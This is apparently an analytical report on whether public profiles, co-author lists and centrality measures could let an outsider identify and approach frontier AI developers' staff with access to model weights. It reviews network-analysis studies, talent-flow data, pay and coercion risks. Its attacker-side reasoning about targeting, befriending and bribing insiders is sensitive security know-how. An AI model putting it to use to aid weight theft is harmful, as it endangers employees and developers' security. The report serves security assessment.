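Sparrow preferred two measures for finding the weak points of a criminal network. One was betweenness, which measures how busy each person would be in passing on messages, and the other was the number of extra pieces the network would split into without that person. Heather and Ike are the only people whose removal would break the kite in two. Sparrow considered closeness less useful for this purpose, yet it was the best measure for finding managers in 2013. Both can be true, because the person whose arrest would cut a supply line need not be the boss. But together they suggest that a measure's success with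 managers is a poor guide to how well it would find anyone else.

### The hijackers, mapped afterwards

Valdis Krebs, a consultant who had mapped many project teams inside companies, tried the method on the hijackers of 11 September 2001. *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) draws on reports in major newspapers, which named the 19 hijackers within about a week of the attacks. Krebs drew the strongest ties between people who had lived or studied together, weaker ties between those who had travelled or attended meetings together, and the weakest between those with only a recorded payment or an occasional meeting.

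The final map showed the hijackers and their known direct contacts, 37 people in all. Mohamed Atta, whom investigators already regarded as the ringleader, ranked first on both degree, with 15 ties, and closeness. Nawaf Alhazmi ranked first on betweenness.

Krebs wrote that the scores "do not necessarily confirm" that Atta led the group, because people and ties were missing and a small change could put somebody else on top. Later accounts overstate what the paper showed. Fire and colleagues write that Krebs "succeeded in identifying the conspiracy leader", and Connor writes in a newspaper article, *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*, that Atta scored highest on all three measures.

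Krebs's tables show such a change. The first map included only the 19 hijackers and their long-standing ties, and eight of the others had a shorter average distance to the rest than Atta did. After Krebs added six ties from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas, Atta shared first place with Alhazmi.

Finding a known leader in hindsight is much weaker evidence than predicting an unknown one. Krebs started the map from 19 names that the attack had revealed, whereas somebody trying to prevent the attack would have had to pick those names out of a far larger population. Krebs acknowledges that mapping a network is fairly easy after the event and much harder in time to stop a crime.

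Once investigators and reporters suspected that Atta was in charge, they also had good reason to look most thoroughly into Atta's contacts, and each contact they found raised Atta's degree. Sparrow's warning applies here too. Some of Atta's high score may be an artefact of this attention, and the map can't show how much.

There is also no count of how often such rankings fail. An analyst who already knows the answer can try several measures and versions of the map and notice the ones that fit. With three measures and two leading candidates, it would have been easy to read the results as pointing to Alhazmi if he had been the ringleader. One network can't show how often the top-ranked person in other networks is unimportant.

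A fair test would fix the data and the measure, and record the names it ranks highest, before finding out who leads. Fire and colleagues came closer to this than Krebs did because they ranked people before looking up their jobs, so their success in identifying managers is better evidence than Krebs's map of the hijackers.

### What a high score can reflect

These measures use only who is tied to whom and include no information about authority. Anything that gives a person more ties, or better-placed ones, can raise their score.

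Sociability could make an employee look well connected without any change in their job, for example if they joined an amateur sports team. Fire and colleagues found such a team in one company's graph. Judging by its size and density, a typical member had about 35 friends on the team alone, while the average person in the graph had 34 friends at the firm in total.

Long service has a similar effect. Sparrow noted that criminal relationships strengthen and fade over time, but a Facebook friendship remains until somebody deletes it. If employees add five colleagues a year and never remove any, a technician with twelve years at the firm has 60 ties, while a director who joined last year has five.

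*Centrality* ranks male tennis professionals by PageRank, using their matches from 1968 to 2021, and places Jimmy Connors second, ahead of Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal. His long career helped, because PageRank does not distinguish years of good results from a shorter period of dominance.

Heavy use of the site also raises a person's rank. An employee who accepts every request from a colleague will outrank an equally popular one who logs in twice a year.

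Centrality can help identify managers even if it measures only length of service, since people who stay at a firm for a long time may both collect friends and get promoted. But for an attacker seeking access to weights, it matters why managers score highly. If it is because their work brings them into contact with many people, the ranking will tend to miss a specialist who looks after the weight storage and deals with three colleagues. If it is because of long service, the ranking will find that specialist only if they have been there for years.

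Krebs's network of hijackers illustrates the difference between ties and abilities. Many of the ties were concentrated around the pilots, and Krebs called them the "richest targets" for removal because they had scarce skills as well as connections. But Krebs knew who the pilots were from the investigation. The graph recorded who had lived, travelled and trained together, so someone with only the graph could not have worked out which hijackers could fly.

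## How often the ranking is right

To test their rankings, Fire and colleagues looked up the jobs of the top ten and top twenty people on each of the eight measures at each of the six firms. They read each person's Facebook and LinkedIn profiles, and searched Google if those weren't enough. They counted anyone with a management post as a manager, from team leaders and project managers up to vice presidents.

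The score for each list is its precision, the share of people on it who really are what the method says they are. If 15 of the 20 highest-ranked people are managers, precision at 20 is 0.75. These are the averages over the six firms:

| Measure | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Communicability | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| HITS | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Eigenvector | 0.80 | 0.73 |
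| Degree | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Betweenness | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Load | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| PageRank | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The choice of centrality measure made little difference. For a list of twenty people, the best and worst measures' scores differ by 0.06, or about one person. Closeness scores highest for a list of twenty, but betweenness and load score highest for a list of ten.

### Compared with a random pick

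A precision of 0.76 would be impressive if one employee in twenty were a manager, and worthless if three in four were. The comparison that matters is with the base rate, the share of managers in the whole group, which a random pick would match on average. Dividing one by the other gives the lift:

lift = precision / base rate

A lift of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance. The base rates below come from the 4,767 employees whose jobs Fire and colleagues could establish. The precision figures are for the ranking by closeness.

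| Firm | Jobs known | Base rate | Managers in top 20 | Precision at 20 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, hardware | 84 | 0.24 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Small, software | 168 | 0.45 | 15 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Medium, telecoms | 461 | 0.49 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Medium, software | 1,511 | 0.15 | 14 | 0.82 | 5.6 |
| Large, IT | 1,619 | 0.29 | 15 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| Large, technology | 924 | 0.50 | 16 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

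Random picks would have had an average precision of about 0.35, and ranking by closeness roughly doubled that. The most impressive result was at the medium software firm, where only about one in seven people with known jobs was a manager, yet most of the top twenty were managers. The large technology firm had a perfect score, but half the people with known jobs there were managers, so no method could have had a lift above 2.

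The ranking may not have worked at all at the small hardware firm. It found six managers where a random pick would find about five. A random pick would do at least as well about one time in three, compared with less than one time in a hundred at each of the other five firms. Most of the managers the researchers identified at the hardware firm led research and development teams, and someone who leads five engineers may have no more friends at the firm than the engineers do.

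### Problems with the check

The table lists a precision of 1.00 for the large technology firm, but 16 managers in the top twenty should give 0.80. The published figures are consistent only if the researchers left out anyone whose job they couldn't establish, which would be four people there and three at the medium software firm. If none of those seven was a manager, the average precision falls from 0.76 to 0.71.

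That correction is small, but the same rule limits what the test can show about secrecy. Of the 85 managers in the closeness lists, 34 had not stated their post on Facebook, and Fire and colleagues describe these as hidden management positions. But the researchers could count them as managers only because their jobs appeared on LinkedIn, in a search engine or on the company's website. A manager who kept the job off the internet would have been left out of the calculation. So the ranking can point to managers who do not state their job on Facebook, but nobody has shown that it can find those whose jobs appear on no public page. A missing job title does not suggest concealment either, since most employees gave no job details on Facebook.

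It is also unclear how many of the "managers" manage anyone. *A Study of the Online Profile of Enterprise Users* (Bozzon, Efstathiades and colleagues, 2014) compared the LinkedIn profiles of about 9,100 IBM staff, found through the connections of IBM volunteers, with the company's internal directory. According to the directory, 2,233 of these staff (25 per cent) managed someone. The word "manager" appeared 745 times in their LinkedIn headlines and 1,419 times in the headlines of staff who managed nobody.

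"Project manager" was an even worse guide. It appeared 38 times among the real managers and 252 times among everyone else, so only 13 per cent of the headlines with this title belonged to people who managed staff. That is about half the base rate, so an IBM employee who claimed to be a project manager was less likely to manage people than a colleague picked at random.

The employees' headlines were mostly accurate. Three quarters matched the job role in IBM's directory word for word, and another 13 per cent meant much the same thing. Companies give the title to people who coordinate work as well as to people who have subordinates. Fire and colleagues counted both, so their method may be finding coordinators as much as bosses. Coordinators are likely to have many ties, whether or not anybody reports to them.

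The base rates are also uncertain, because the 4,767 people are not a random sample. Some were included because they stated a job on Facebook, and others because they were in the samples the researchers used to label the communities or ranked high enough for someone to look them up. If managers state their jobs publicly more often than other staff do, the base rates are too high and the method is better than it looks. At the telecoms firm, a true base rate of 20 per cent would raise the lift from 1.9 to 4.8. If managers state their jobs less often, the base rates are too low and the method is worse than it looks. The study also gives the sample size at the large technology firm as 924 in one place and 1,131 in another, and the larger number would raise the lift there from 2.0 to 2.5.

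### Further down the list

The six closeness lists, each of twenty people, together contained 85 of the 1,470 managers the researchers knew of, or 6 per cent. To find more of them, Fire and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. Each classifier used employees' centrality scores to predict whether they were managers. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the people whose jobs they knew, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing.

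Accuracy, the share of people a classifier labels correctly, can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. At the medium software firm, a program that labels everybody "not a manager" is right 85 per cent of the time but finds no managers.

AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random manager above a random non-manager, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two managers score 9 and 4, and two non-managers score 6 and 2. The manager has the higher score in three of the four ways to pair a manager with a non-manager, so the AUC is 0.75.

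| Firm | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer | Best classifier's accuracy | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, hardware | 76% | 75% | 0.64 |
| Small, software | 55% | 65% | 0.66 |
| Medium, telecoms | 51% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Medium, software | 85% | 87% | 0.70 |
| Large, IT | 71% | 72% | 0.65 |
| Large, technology | 50% | 59% | 0.57 |

At three of the six firms, the best classifier was at most two percentage points more accurate than the constant guess, and at one of those three it was slightly less accurate. Five of the eight classifiers were less accurate than the constant guess at the medium software firm, as were six of the eight at the large IT firm. These results contradict Fire and colleagues' own statement that every classifier beat the constant guess at every firm except the small hardware firm.

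The AUC figures are also optimistic, because each firm's figure comes from the best of eight classifiers, chosen after the results were known. An attacker would have to choose one beforehand. The most consistent of the eight, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), had an average AUC of about 0.60.

One published AUC must be wrong, though, and correcting it might make the method look better. At the large technology firm, a classifier that gives each person the majority label of the ten most similar people had an accuracy of 59 per cent but an AUC of 0.24, far worse than guessing. Its accuracy and other published scores imply that it labelled about 65 per cent of managers and 47 per cent of non-managers as managers. It must then have ranked the manager higher in at least 0.65 × 0.53 = 0.34 of the pairs of a manager and a non-manager, so its AUC can't be below 0.34.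 If the scale was reversed, the true AUC is 0.76.

A ranking can have a mediocre AUC and still be precise at the top of the list. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 30 are managers. Ten of them run departments and have far more ties to colleagues than anyone else. The other twenty lead small teams and have no more ties than the people they lead. A ranking by ties puts the ten department heads first, so precision at 10 is perfect. The team leaders are scattered at random among the remaining 90 places, so precision at 20 falls to about 0.61. A department head always outranks a non-manager and a team leader does so half the time, so the AUC is (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.67.

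Something like this probably happened at the real firms. If so, the ranking is useful for finding a few managers when it doesn't matter which ones, but much less useful for compiling a complete list or finding a particular person whose job doesn't involve knowing many colleagues.

### The same idea on Twitter

In *Analysing centralities for organisational role inference in online social networks*, Sánchez-Corcuera, Bilbao-Jayo and colleagues (2021) at the University of Deusto in Spain adapted the Facebook method to Twitter, now X. They collected accounts of staff at three multinationals and recorded who followed whom. They used LinkedIn to sort 3,869 people into executives (only 106), managers and ordinary employees.

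They scored their classifiers by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the true cases that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The headline scores average the F1 for the three roles, weighted by how many people have each role. The best classifier averaged 0.71 over the three firms, against 0.69 for the Fire and Puzis method on the same data. Both did better than a program that called everyone an ordinary employee, which would have scored about 0.50.

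An attacker may not have a labelled list of the target's staff to train on. The fairer test for that case is to train a classifier on two of the firms and test it on the third. When the researchers did this, their method scored 0.66 and the older one 0.59.

These averages mostly reflect how well the classifiers recognised ordinary employees, who made up half to 70 per cent of the staff in the data. Sánchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested how well a single centrality measure could pick out each role. Even with the best measure for each firm, F1 was only 0.26 to 0.27 for executives, compared with 0.40 to 0.58 for managers and 0.70 to 0.87 for ordinary employees. At the engineering company, which had 57 executives in the data, a program that named 57 people and got about 15 right would have an F1 of about 0.27. Nearly three quarters of the names would be wrong, but this is still much better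 than choosing at random, because only 7.5 per cent of the staff were executives.

A classifier that used only the number of colleagues following a person scored zero for executives at all three firms, meaning it correctly identified none of them. This may be partly because executives are rare. A classifier with only one weak clue will usually do best by never guessing "executive".

### Tests on company email

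Email logs should be a much better source than friend lists, because they record who communicates at work and cover nearly everyone. A method that performs poorly on email logs is unlikely to perform well on an outsider's partial view.

*Email as Spectroscopy*, by Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman, is the study that Fire and colleagues cite as their closest forerunner. It used 185,773 messages sent between 485 employees of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories over about three months. The researchers counted two people as tied if they had exchanged at least 30 messages, with at least five from each. This left 367 people and 1,110 ties.

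Tyler and colleagues used betweenness to divide the staff into communities, not to detect leaders, as Fire and colleagues write. To look for leaders, they had a computer draw the graph as if each tie were a spring and the people repelled one another, which tends to put well-connected people in the middle. They then measured how many levels each person was below the laboratory director. The 23 people nearest the centre averaged 2.05 levels below, and the next three rings averaged 3.43, 3.88 and 4.01. People in the outermost ring were closer to the director again, averaging 3.66.

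*Information Dynamics in the Networked World*, by Huberman and Adamic, explains one exception to the pattern. Six people near the edge of the graph handled relations with universities. They reported directly to the head of the laboratories, but nobody reported to them and their work was separate from the laboratories' daily business. Any method based on position in the graph would overlook them despite their high rank.

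Tyler and colleagues also interviewed sixteen employees, who all agreed that the community the program had put them in was real. This supports the division into groups, and each of the seven groups they asked about contained a leader. But the interviews don't show that the program could tell which member was the leader, and the study gives no precision for a ranking.

Much of the later research used the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022) review this work in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*. Researchers have ranked Enron's staff by the number of emails they sent, by how quickly others replied, by standard centrality measures and by a version of PageRank for email. But the collection covers only 158 employees, mostly upper management, so it provides little evidence of how well a ranking separates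 managers from everyone else. Enron's full hierarchy also isn't public. Its staff may have communicated unusually as the company neared collapse. One study found that they bypassed the formal hierarchy more during the crisis than in earlier months.

Josephs and colleagues had far better data. They used a month of Microsoft's email from 2019 and knew who each of about 197,000 employees reported to. People higher in the company had more email contacts on average, and within teams they also scored higher on closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality. Rebuilding the hierarchy from the email was much harder. The researchers tried two published methods on 72 teams, and neither consistently beat a crude baseline. The best results came from a simple rule that links everybody into a tree along the heaviest email traffic and makes no assumptions about how managers behave. It recovered the top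 of the hierarchy better than the lower levels, as the 2013 ranking seems to have done.

*The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri, 2025), a later study of Microsoft, gives something closer to a precision figure. It ranked staff by PageRank in three networks and looked at the top 5 per cent in each: email, instant messages and Engage, an internal social network where employees post, comment and react.

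| Network | Top 5% with no subordinates | Top 5% with subordinates | Rank correlation with number of subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant messages | 63% | 37% | 0.25 |
| Email | 72% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Internal social network | 83% | 17% | 0.01 |

A rank correlation of 0 means two rankings are unrelated. Most of the best-placed people in all three networks managed nobody, and the pattern was the same for the top 1 per cent. The study doesn't give the share of Microsoft's employees who were managers. If the average manager had eight direct reports, about one employee in eight would be a manager, and the lifts would be roughly 3.0 for instant messages, 2.2 for email and 1.4 for the internal social network.

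These lifts are similar to several of those in the 2013 study, but the precision is far lower. The main reason may be that Microsoft's definition counts only people with subordinates. The Microsoft list is also much longer, since 5 per cent of its staff is thousands of people, and precision tends to fall further down a ranking. Engage, the internal social network, looks most like public social media, and PageRank there was almost unrelated to an employee's rank. But a tie on Engage may mean only that one employee viewed another's post, so this result doesn't refute the one from mutual Facebook friendships.

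Nobody appears to have repeated the 2013 test on public profiles in 2025 or 2026. Recent research has tended to use data from inside companies. *Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* (2025), for example, combines centrality with information about what employees write, which an outsider wouldn't have. The figure of 0.76 still comes only from 2012 data on six firms from one platform.

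### What missing people and ties do to a ranking

An outsider's graph always has gaps. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt studied the effect of gaps and other errors in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006). They generated random networks, deleted or added people and ties at random, and compared the centrality scores before and after. Accuracy fell smoothly as the errors increased. The centrality measures responded in very similar ways, so switching between them doesn't make up for poor data. Dense networks withstood most kinds of error best, but missing ties did less damage in sparse ones.

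Gaps in real data, such as those the 2013 crawler left, are rarely random. In *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, Shvydun (2025) criticised earlier work for assuming random errors and instead tested 16 measures on 113 mostly real networks. Some measures were much more sensitive to incomplete data than others. But most of the networks had fewer than 100 members, and about 44 per cent of them linked film characters who appear in the same scenes, so the results may not carry over to a large company.

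A crawler that finds a random third of a firm's staff will find, on average, about seven of the twenty best-connected people, so about thirteen names on its top-twenty list will be wrong. Missing ties will also distort the order of those it does find. Suppose one employee has 60 friends at the firm and another has 48. In a graph with a random third of their colleagues, they will have about 20 and 16 visible friends, and the second will look at least as well connected as the first about one time in four. The 2013 crawler should have done better than this because it favoured people with many friends at the firm.

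The 2013 precision figures already reflect some of this damage because the researchers calculated them from incomplete graphs. But the figures exclude managers the crawler never found, and a graph built today would have different gaps.

Many reporting relationships would be missing from LinkedIn even if every connection list were public. Bozzon and colleagues compared the connections of 129 IBM volunteers with the company's internal directory. Of the volunteers who managed nobody, only 46 per cent were connected to their own manager, and 17 per cent to their manager's manager. At that rate, a manager with eight direct reports would be connected, on average, to fewer than four of them, and the manager's place in the ranking would depend mostly on their other connections.

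## What frontier AI developers' staff make public

Fire and colleagues tested their method on technology companies whose staff ranged from chip designers to salespeople. Frontier AI developers also employ researchers who put their names on papers, make the news when they change jobs and argue in public about whether their work is safe. These habits could help an attacker rebuild the staff network or approach a person, though some help with only one of these and some with neither.

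SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), from an investment firm that tracks careers, also finds that staffing at six AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is converging with that at large technology companies. Human resources and recruiting make up 9.2 per cent of the developers' staff, finance 5.1 per cent and legal 2.3 per cent, all higher shares than at the technology companies. About one employee in six therefore works in a department that rarely writes papers, and their public traces probably resemble those of office staff elsewhere. The recruiters might even be more visible on LinkedIn than the researchers, because their job is to contact people.

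SignalFire left Meta's AI staff out of the comparison because LinkedIn does not list them separately from the rest of Meta. An outsider who searched for staff by employer would have the same difficulty.

### Names on technical reports

A developer that releases a model often publishes a technical report naming the people who worked on it. An outsider can copy the names without a crawler or a fake account, and no privacy setting hides them. Finding staff, the slowest part of the 2012 method, is therefore much easier.

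A model report's author list is much less useful for finding out who works with whom. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. If every pair of authors counts as a tie, each author has 3,294 ties, so every centrality measure gives them all the same score. The order of the names doesn't help either, because whoever arranged the first 43 made their initials spell out a hidden message instead of ranking people by contribution.

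Author lists also go out of date. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have since left the company. DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other work within a year. A graph built from that paper would include many former employees and link many people who no longer work together.

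Frontier AI developers have started to publish less research, as The Information reported in June 2026. At DeepMind, according to Nolan, the change included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. But publishing fewer papers does not remove names from those that are published. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has credited more people over time, and its reports show how much detail a contributor list can contain.

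### The researchers behind DeepSeek

The published study closest to an outsider's map of a frontier developer's staff is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution on where DeepSeek's researchers had trained. Zegart and Johnston took 223 names from the company's first five papers and found 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, authors and institutions. They then used automated scripts to arrange each person's recorded affiliations by date into a career history.

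The table gives the authors and labels from the study, with the number of co-author pairs each paper creates. The 223 people could form 24,753 pairs.

| Paper | Authors | How it labelled people | Pairs of co-authors | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | 86 | Separate list of 53 non-authors in business, compliance, data annotation and design | 3,655 | 15% |
| V2, May 2024 | 156 | Research and engineering 105, data annotation 31, business and compliance 18, two people in two groups | 12,090 | 49% |
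| Coder-V2, June 2024 | 39 | Core contributors 4, contributors 35 | 741 | 3% |
| V3, December 2024 | 197 | Research and engineering 148, data annotation 30, business and compliance 17, two people in two groups | 19,306 | 78% |
| R1, January 2025 | 200 | Core contributors 18, contributors 176 (the paper and its online listing name slightly different people) | 19,900 | 80% |

The V3 paper alone connects more than three quarters of all possible pairs. Zegart and Johnston did not calculate centrality, but they identified 31 people who had worked on all five papers and called them the "Key Team". Everyone else shares at least one paper with each of these 31, so all 31 would have the highest possible degree and closeness scores. An attacker who wanted the top twenty would have to choose among the 31 by some other means.

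Weighting each tie by 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper, is the usual correction for long author lists, but it would not separate them either. Each author has n − 1 ties from a paper, so each paper adds 1 to each of its authors' totals. Ranking people by total weight is therefore the same as ranking them by number of papers, and the 31 still rank equally.

Membership of the Key Team also depends heavily on a single paper. Coder-V2, a model for writing software, had only 39 authors, made up of the Key Team's 31 members and eight others. Another 50 people worked on exactly four of the five papers. At most eight of them worked on Coder-V2, so at least 42 missed the Key Team only because they did not work on that model. Some of them may be as important to the company as the Key Team's members.

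The labels reveal more than the ties do. They separate researchers and engineers from people who label data or handle compliance, and two papers mark about a tenth of their authors as core contributors. An outsider can read these labels without building a graph. But the research and engineering group in the V3 paper contains 148 people, and its label does not show who designed the model and who looked after the storage. The core labels also need checking, because the study says that all four core contributors to Coder-V2 were also core contributors to R1, but its appendix marks only one of them that way.

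### When the career history belongs to someone else

Of the 201 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one. Some of these histories probably mix up different people. The American institutions listed include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug company Pfizer. They also include ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. A few AI engineers may have worked in medicine, but the ORCID and Creative Commons listings seem more likely to come from a program misreading the small print of a paper.

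Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested how well OpenAlex distinguishes between authors. They used language models to compile lists of papers for 900 researchers in each of China, the United States and Europe. Of the Chinese researchers, 87 had more than one OpenAlex identity and 72 had none. Of the American researchers, 54 had more than one and 108 had none. In both countries, about 18 per cent of the researchers had one fault or the other.

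OpenAlex also merged different people who shared a name. One name in the test had three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three people. Chinese names are especially easy to confuse in the Latin alphabet, because names with different Chinese characters can be spelled the same way.

This weakens the finding about careers in America. Of the 49 people with an American affiliation, 31 had it for only one year, and a single paper by a namesake would look the same in the data. The errors could also make the workforce look more international than it is, since each merged identity brings in another person's institutions.

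The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, adding two papers and raising the number of authors to 356. There were still 31 people on every paper. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so these should be the same 31 unless the researchers changed how they counted. But 14 of the Key Team had purely Chinese careers in the first study and only ten did in the second. Four of them may have gained a foreign affiliation in the year between the studies, or the catalogue may have changed.

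Fire and colleagues had tested whether the people at the top of their rankings were managers, but the study did not do the same for frequent authors. It also did not report who had access to model weights. DeepSeek would be an odd place to study that, because it had published the weights of V3 and R1.

### A small field and frequent moves

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) says frontier AI resembles "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" in which rival companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. Nolan gives figures from Zeki Data, a firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to three rivals: Anthropic (25 per cent), Meta (21 per cent) and OpenAI (14 per cent).

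*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a less closed field in the wider job market. It traces moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, and identifies AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions. In 2022 the 10 per cent of firms that hired the most took 73 per cent of people moving from AI jobs, up from 56 per cent in 2010. The equivalent share for other jobs was about 83 per cent, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring. The ten American firms most central to the network of moves included a bank, a supermarket chain and a car maker.

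Li and colleagues ranked those firms by PageRank, using a network in which each node is a company and each tie records how many people moved between two firms. The published network doesn't show who those people were or whom they knew, so it would not help anyone find a particular employee, though the underlying records might because they contain individual career histories.

Connections between staff at different firms can make it harder to map one firm's network. The 2012 crawler relied on employees having more friends at the firm than outsiders do. A researcher who has just left for a rival may still have dozens of friends at the old employer, while a new recruit may have two or three. The crawler would read the former employee's profile first, and would count that person as current staff if the profile was out of date.

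Rapid hiring makes this worse. The table uses Zeki's figures for the average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022. If a firm's staff grows by a fraction g in a year, at least 1 − 1/(1 + g) of its current staff joined during that year, and more if anybody left.

| Developer | Joiners per leaver | Average yearly growth | Least share of staff hired in a year of average growth |
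|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 60% |

At Anthropic's average growth rate, most of the technical staff would have been there for less than a year. A ranking by friendships would then favour long-serving staff even more than it does at a slow-growing firm.

Despite headlines about high turnover, SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) put Anthropic's retention rate at 80 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that staff moved from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as the other way. An outsider who assumed that staff moved evenly among the developers would guess wrongly about who still knew whom.

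News coverage adds little to the graph because it concentrates on a few people. Nolan's article names about a dozen people who left DeepMind, whereas the data behind it covers 20,900. But an outsider may learn those few people's new employers within days, before they update their profiles. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says that one important hire or departure can lead to others, so a report about one person may help an outsider guess what their close colleagues will do next.

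The field's small size probably has more effect on how an attacker approaches staff. In the Canadian socialbot experiment, people accepted friend requests about three times as often when they shared a friend with the fake account. Former colleagues in this field are spread across several rival firms, so an attacker could gain a shared contact without befriending anyone at the target firm.

Frequent recruitment also gives AI researchers less reason to suspect a stranger who contacts them about a job. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires. If the allegation is true, even genuine recruiters can use job conversations to extract secrets.

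### Arguments about risk and employers

Some AI researchers criticise their employers in public or sign open letters about the dangers of AI. This gives an outsider names and opinions but very little reliable information about who knows whom, because people who sign the same letter may never have met.

A public complaint reveals a grievance, which a friendship graph does not. But disagreeing with an employer is very different from being willing to help a thief. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has a strong reason to keep it from a criminal group or a foreign state. A critic who speaks under their own name also attracts attention that a secret accomplice would want to avoid.

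None of the talent studies measures whether public critics are more likely to misuse their access. A developer that treated criticism as a warning sign would be guessing, and might discourage its staff from raising concerns. At most, a public statement gives a stranger a subject for a first message, as a published paper or a conference talk would.

Much of the discontent that staff make public is anonymous. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the reasons for recent departures included sinking morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. An outsider can learn from this that some employees are unhappy, but not which ones.

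### Staff from many countries

AI developers recruit internationally. Zeki's figures cover their hiring in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia as well as the United States. DeepSeek recruits more domestically, and 98 per cent of its authors with known affiliations had been at a Chinese institution at some point.

Some governments pressure people abroad through relatives still living in their home country. An employee in that position is vulnerable and may need the employer's help. But a person's origin is a poor predictor of whether this will happen to them, and a worse one of whether they would give in. Many people have no close relatives in the country where they were born, and someone born elsewhere may have married into a family there.

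Even a large difference in risk between groups would be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, 400 of them from one country, and a foreign service coerces one in 400 of that group and one in 2,000 of everybody else. The risk is five times as high in the group, but the expected number of victims is 1 in the group and 0.8 outside it. A developer that suspected the whole group would be wrong about 399 of its 400 members and would still miss nearly half of the cases. These rates are invented, but any rare event produces the same problem.

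Public data is also a bad way to establish somebody's background. An affiliation records where a person studied or worked, not their citizenship or where their family lives, and the record may be wrong. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how the catalogue's staff checked about 2.5 million affiliation entries linked to 192 organisations on government watch lists and found 6,191 that belonged to unrelated organisations with similar names. One small American biotechnology firm was linked to a Russian research institute because their acronyms were nearly identical.

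That is only about 0.25 per cent of the entries, and OpenAlex says its matching is more than 98 per cent precise for most academic institutions. But a false link can hold up a researcher's grant or start an investigation into a relationship that never existed. OpenAlex tells analysts never to treat a match as proof of a connection.

Origin does not help much with the graph either. Two employees who attended the same foreign university may be friends, or they may have studied there ten years apart.

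### Very high pay

Some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year in 2025, according to Fortune. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* recounts that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Such pay doesn't show who works with whom, but it could change how an employee responds to a bribe.

High pay should weaken the financial motive for taking a bribe, because better-paid staff have more to lose. If an engineer expects five more years at $10 million a year and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected loss of pay from taking a bribe is $10 million, before counting the risk of prison. For a colleague on $200,000 a year with the same expectations, it is $200,000.

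Wealth doesn't remove the motive to take a bribe. A financial adviser told Axios that even engineers with a lot of company shares often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. Some researchers worry that AI will automate their work and that they have only a few years left to earn so much. These are reasons to seek a better-paid job, though, and do not show that anyone would commit a crime. Researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what their company builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, none of which a bribe offers.

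High pay probably protects better against criminals than against states. Even $10 million is little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so a government that wanted the weights might still consider it cheap. The published figures also cover only a few sought-after researchers, not the engineers and contractors who run developers' storage, so they are a poor guide to what a bribe would be worth to whoever has access to the weights.

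## Whether well-connected staff are the ones who can reach the weights

Whether an employee has access to the weights normally depends on the work they do. Rank and friendships may influence who gets that work, but they don't give access by themselves. The assumption that a well-connected employee can reach the weights is therefore the weakest link between public profiles and theft, and no public study has tested it.

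### How an employee gets access

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for protecting its stronger models. Each role would have its own permissions, and nobody would have permanent, powerful access to the weights. An employee who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security key and get another employee's approval. The permission would be temporary and cover as little as possible.

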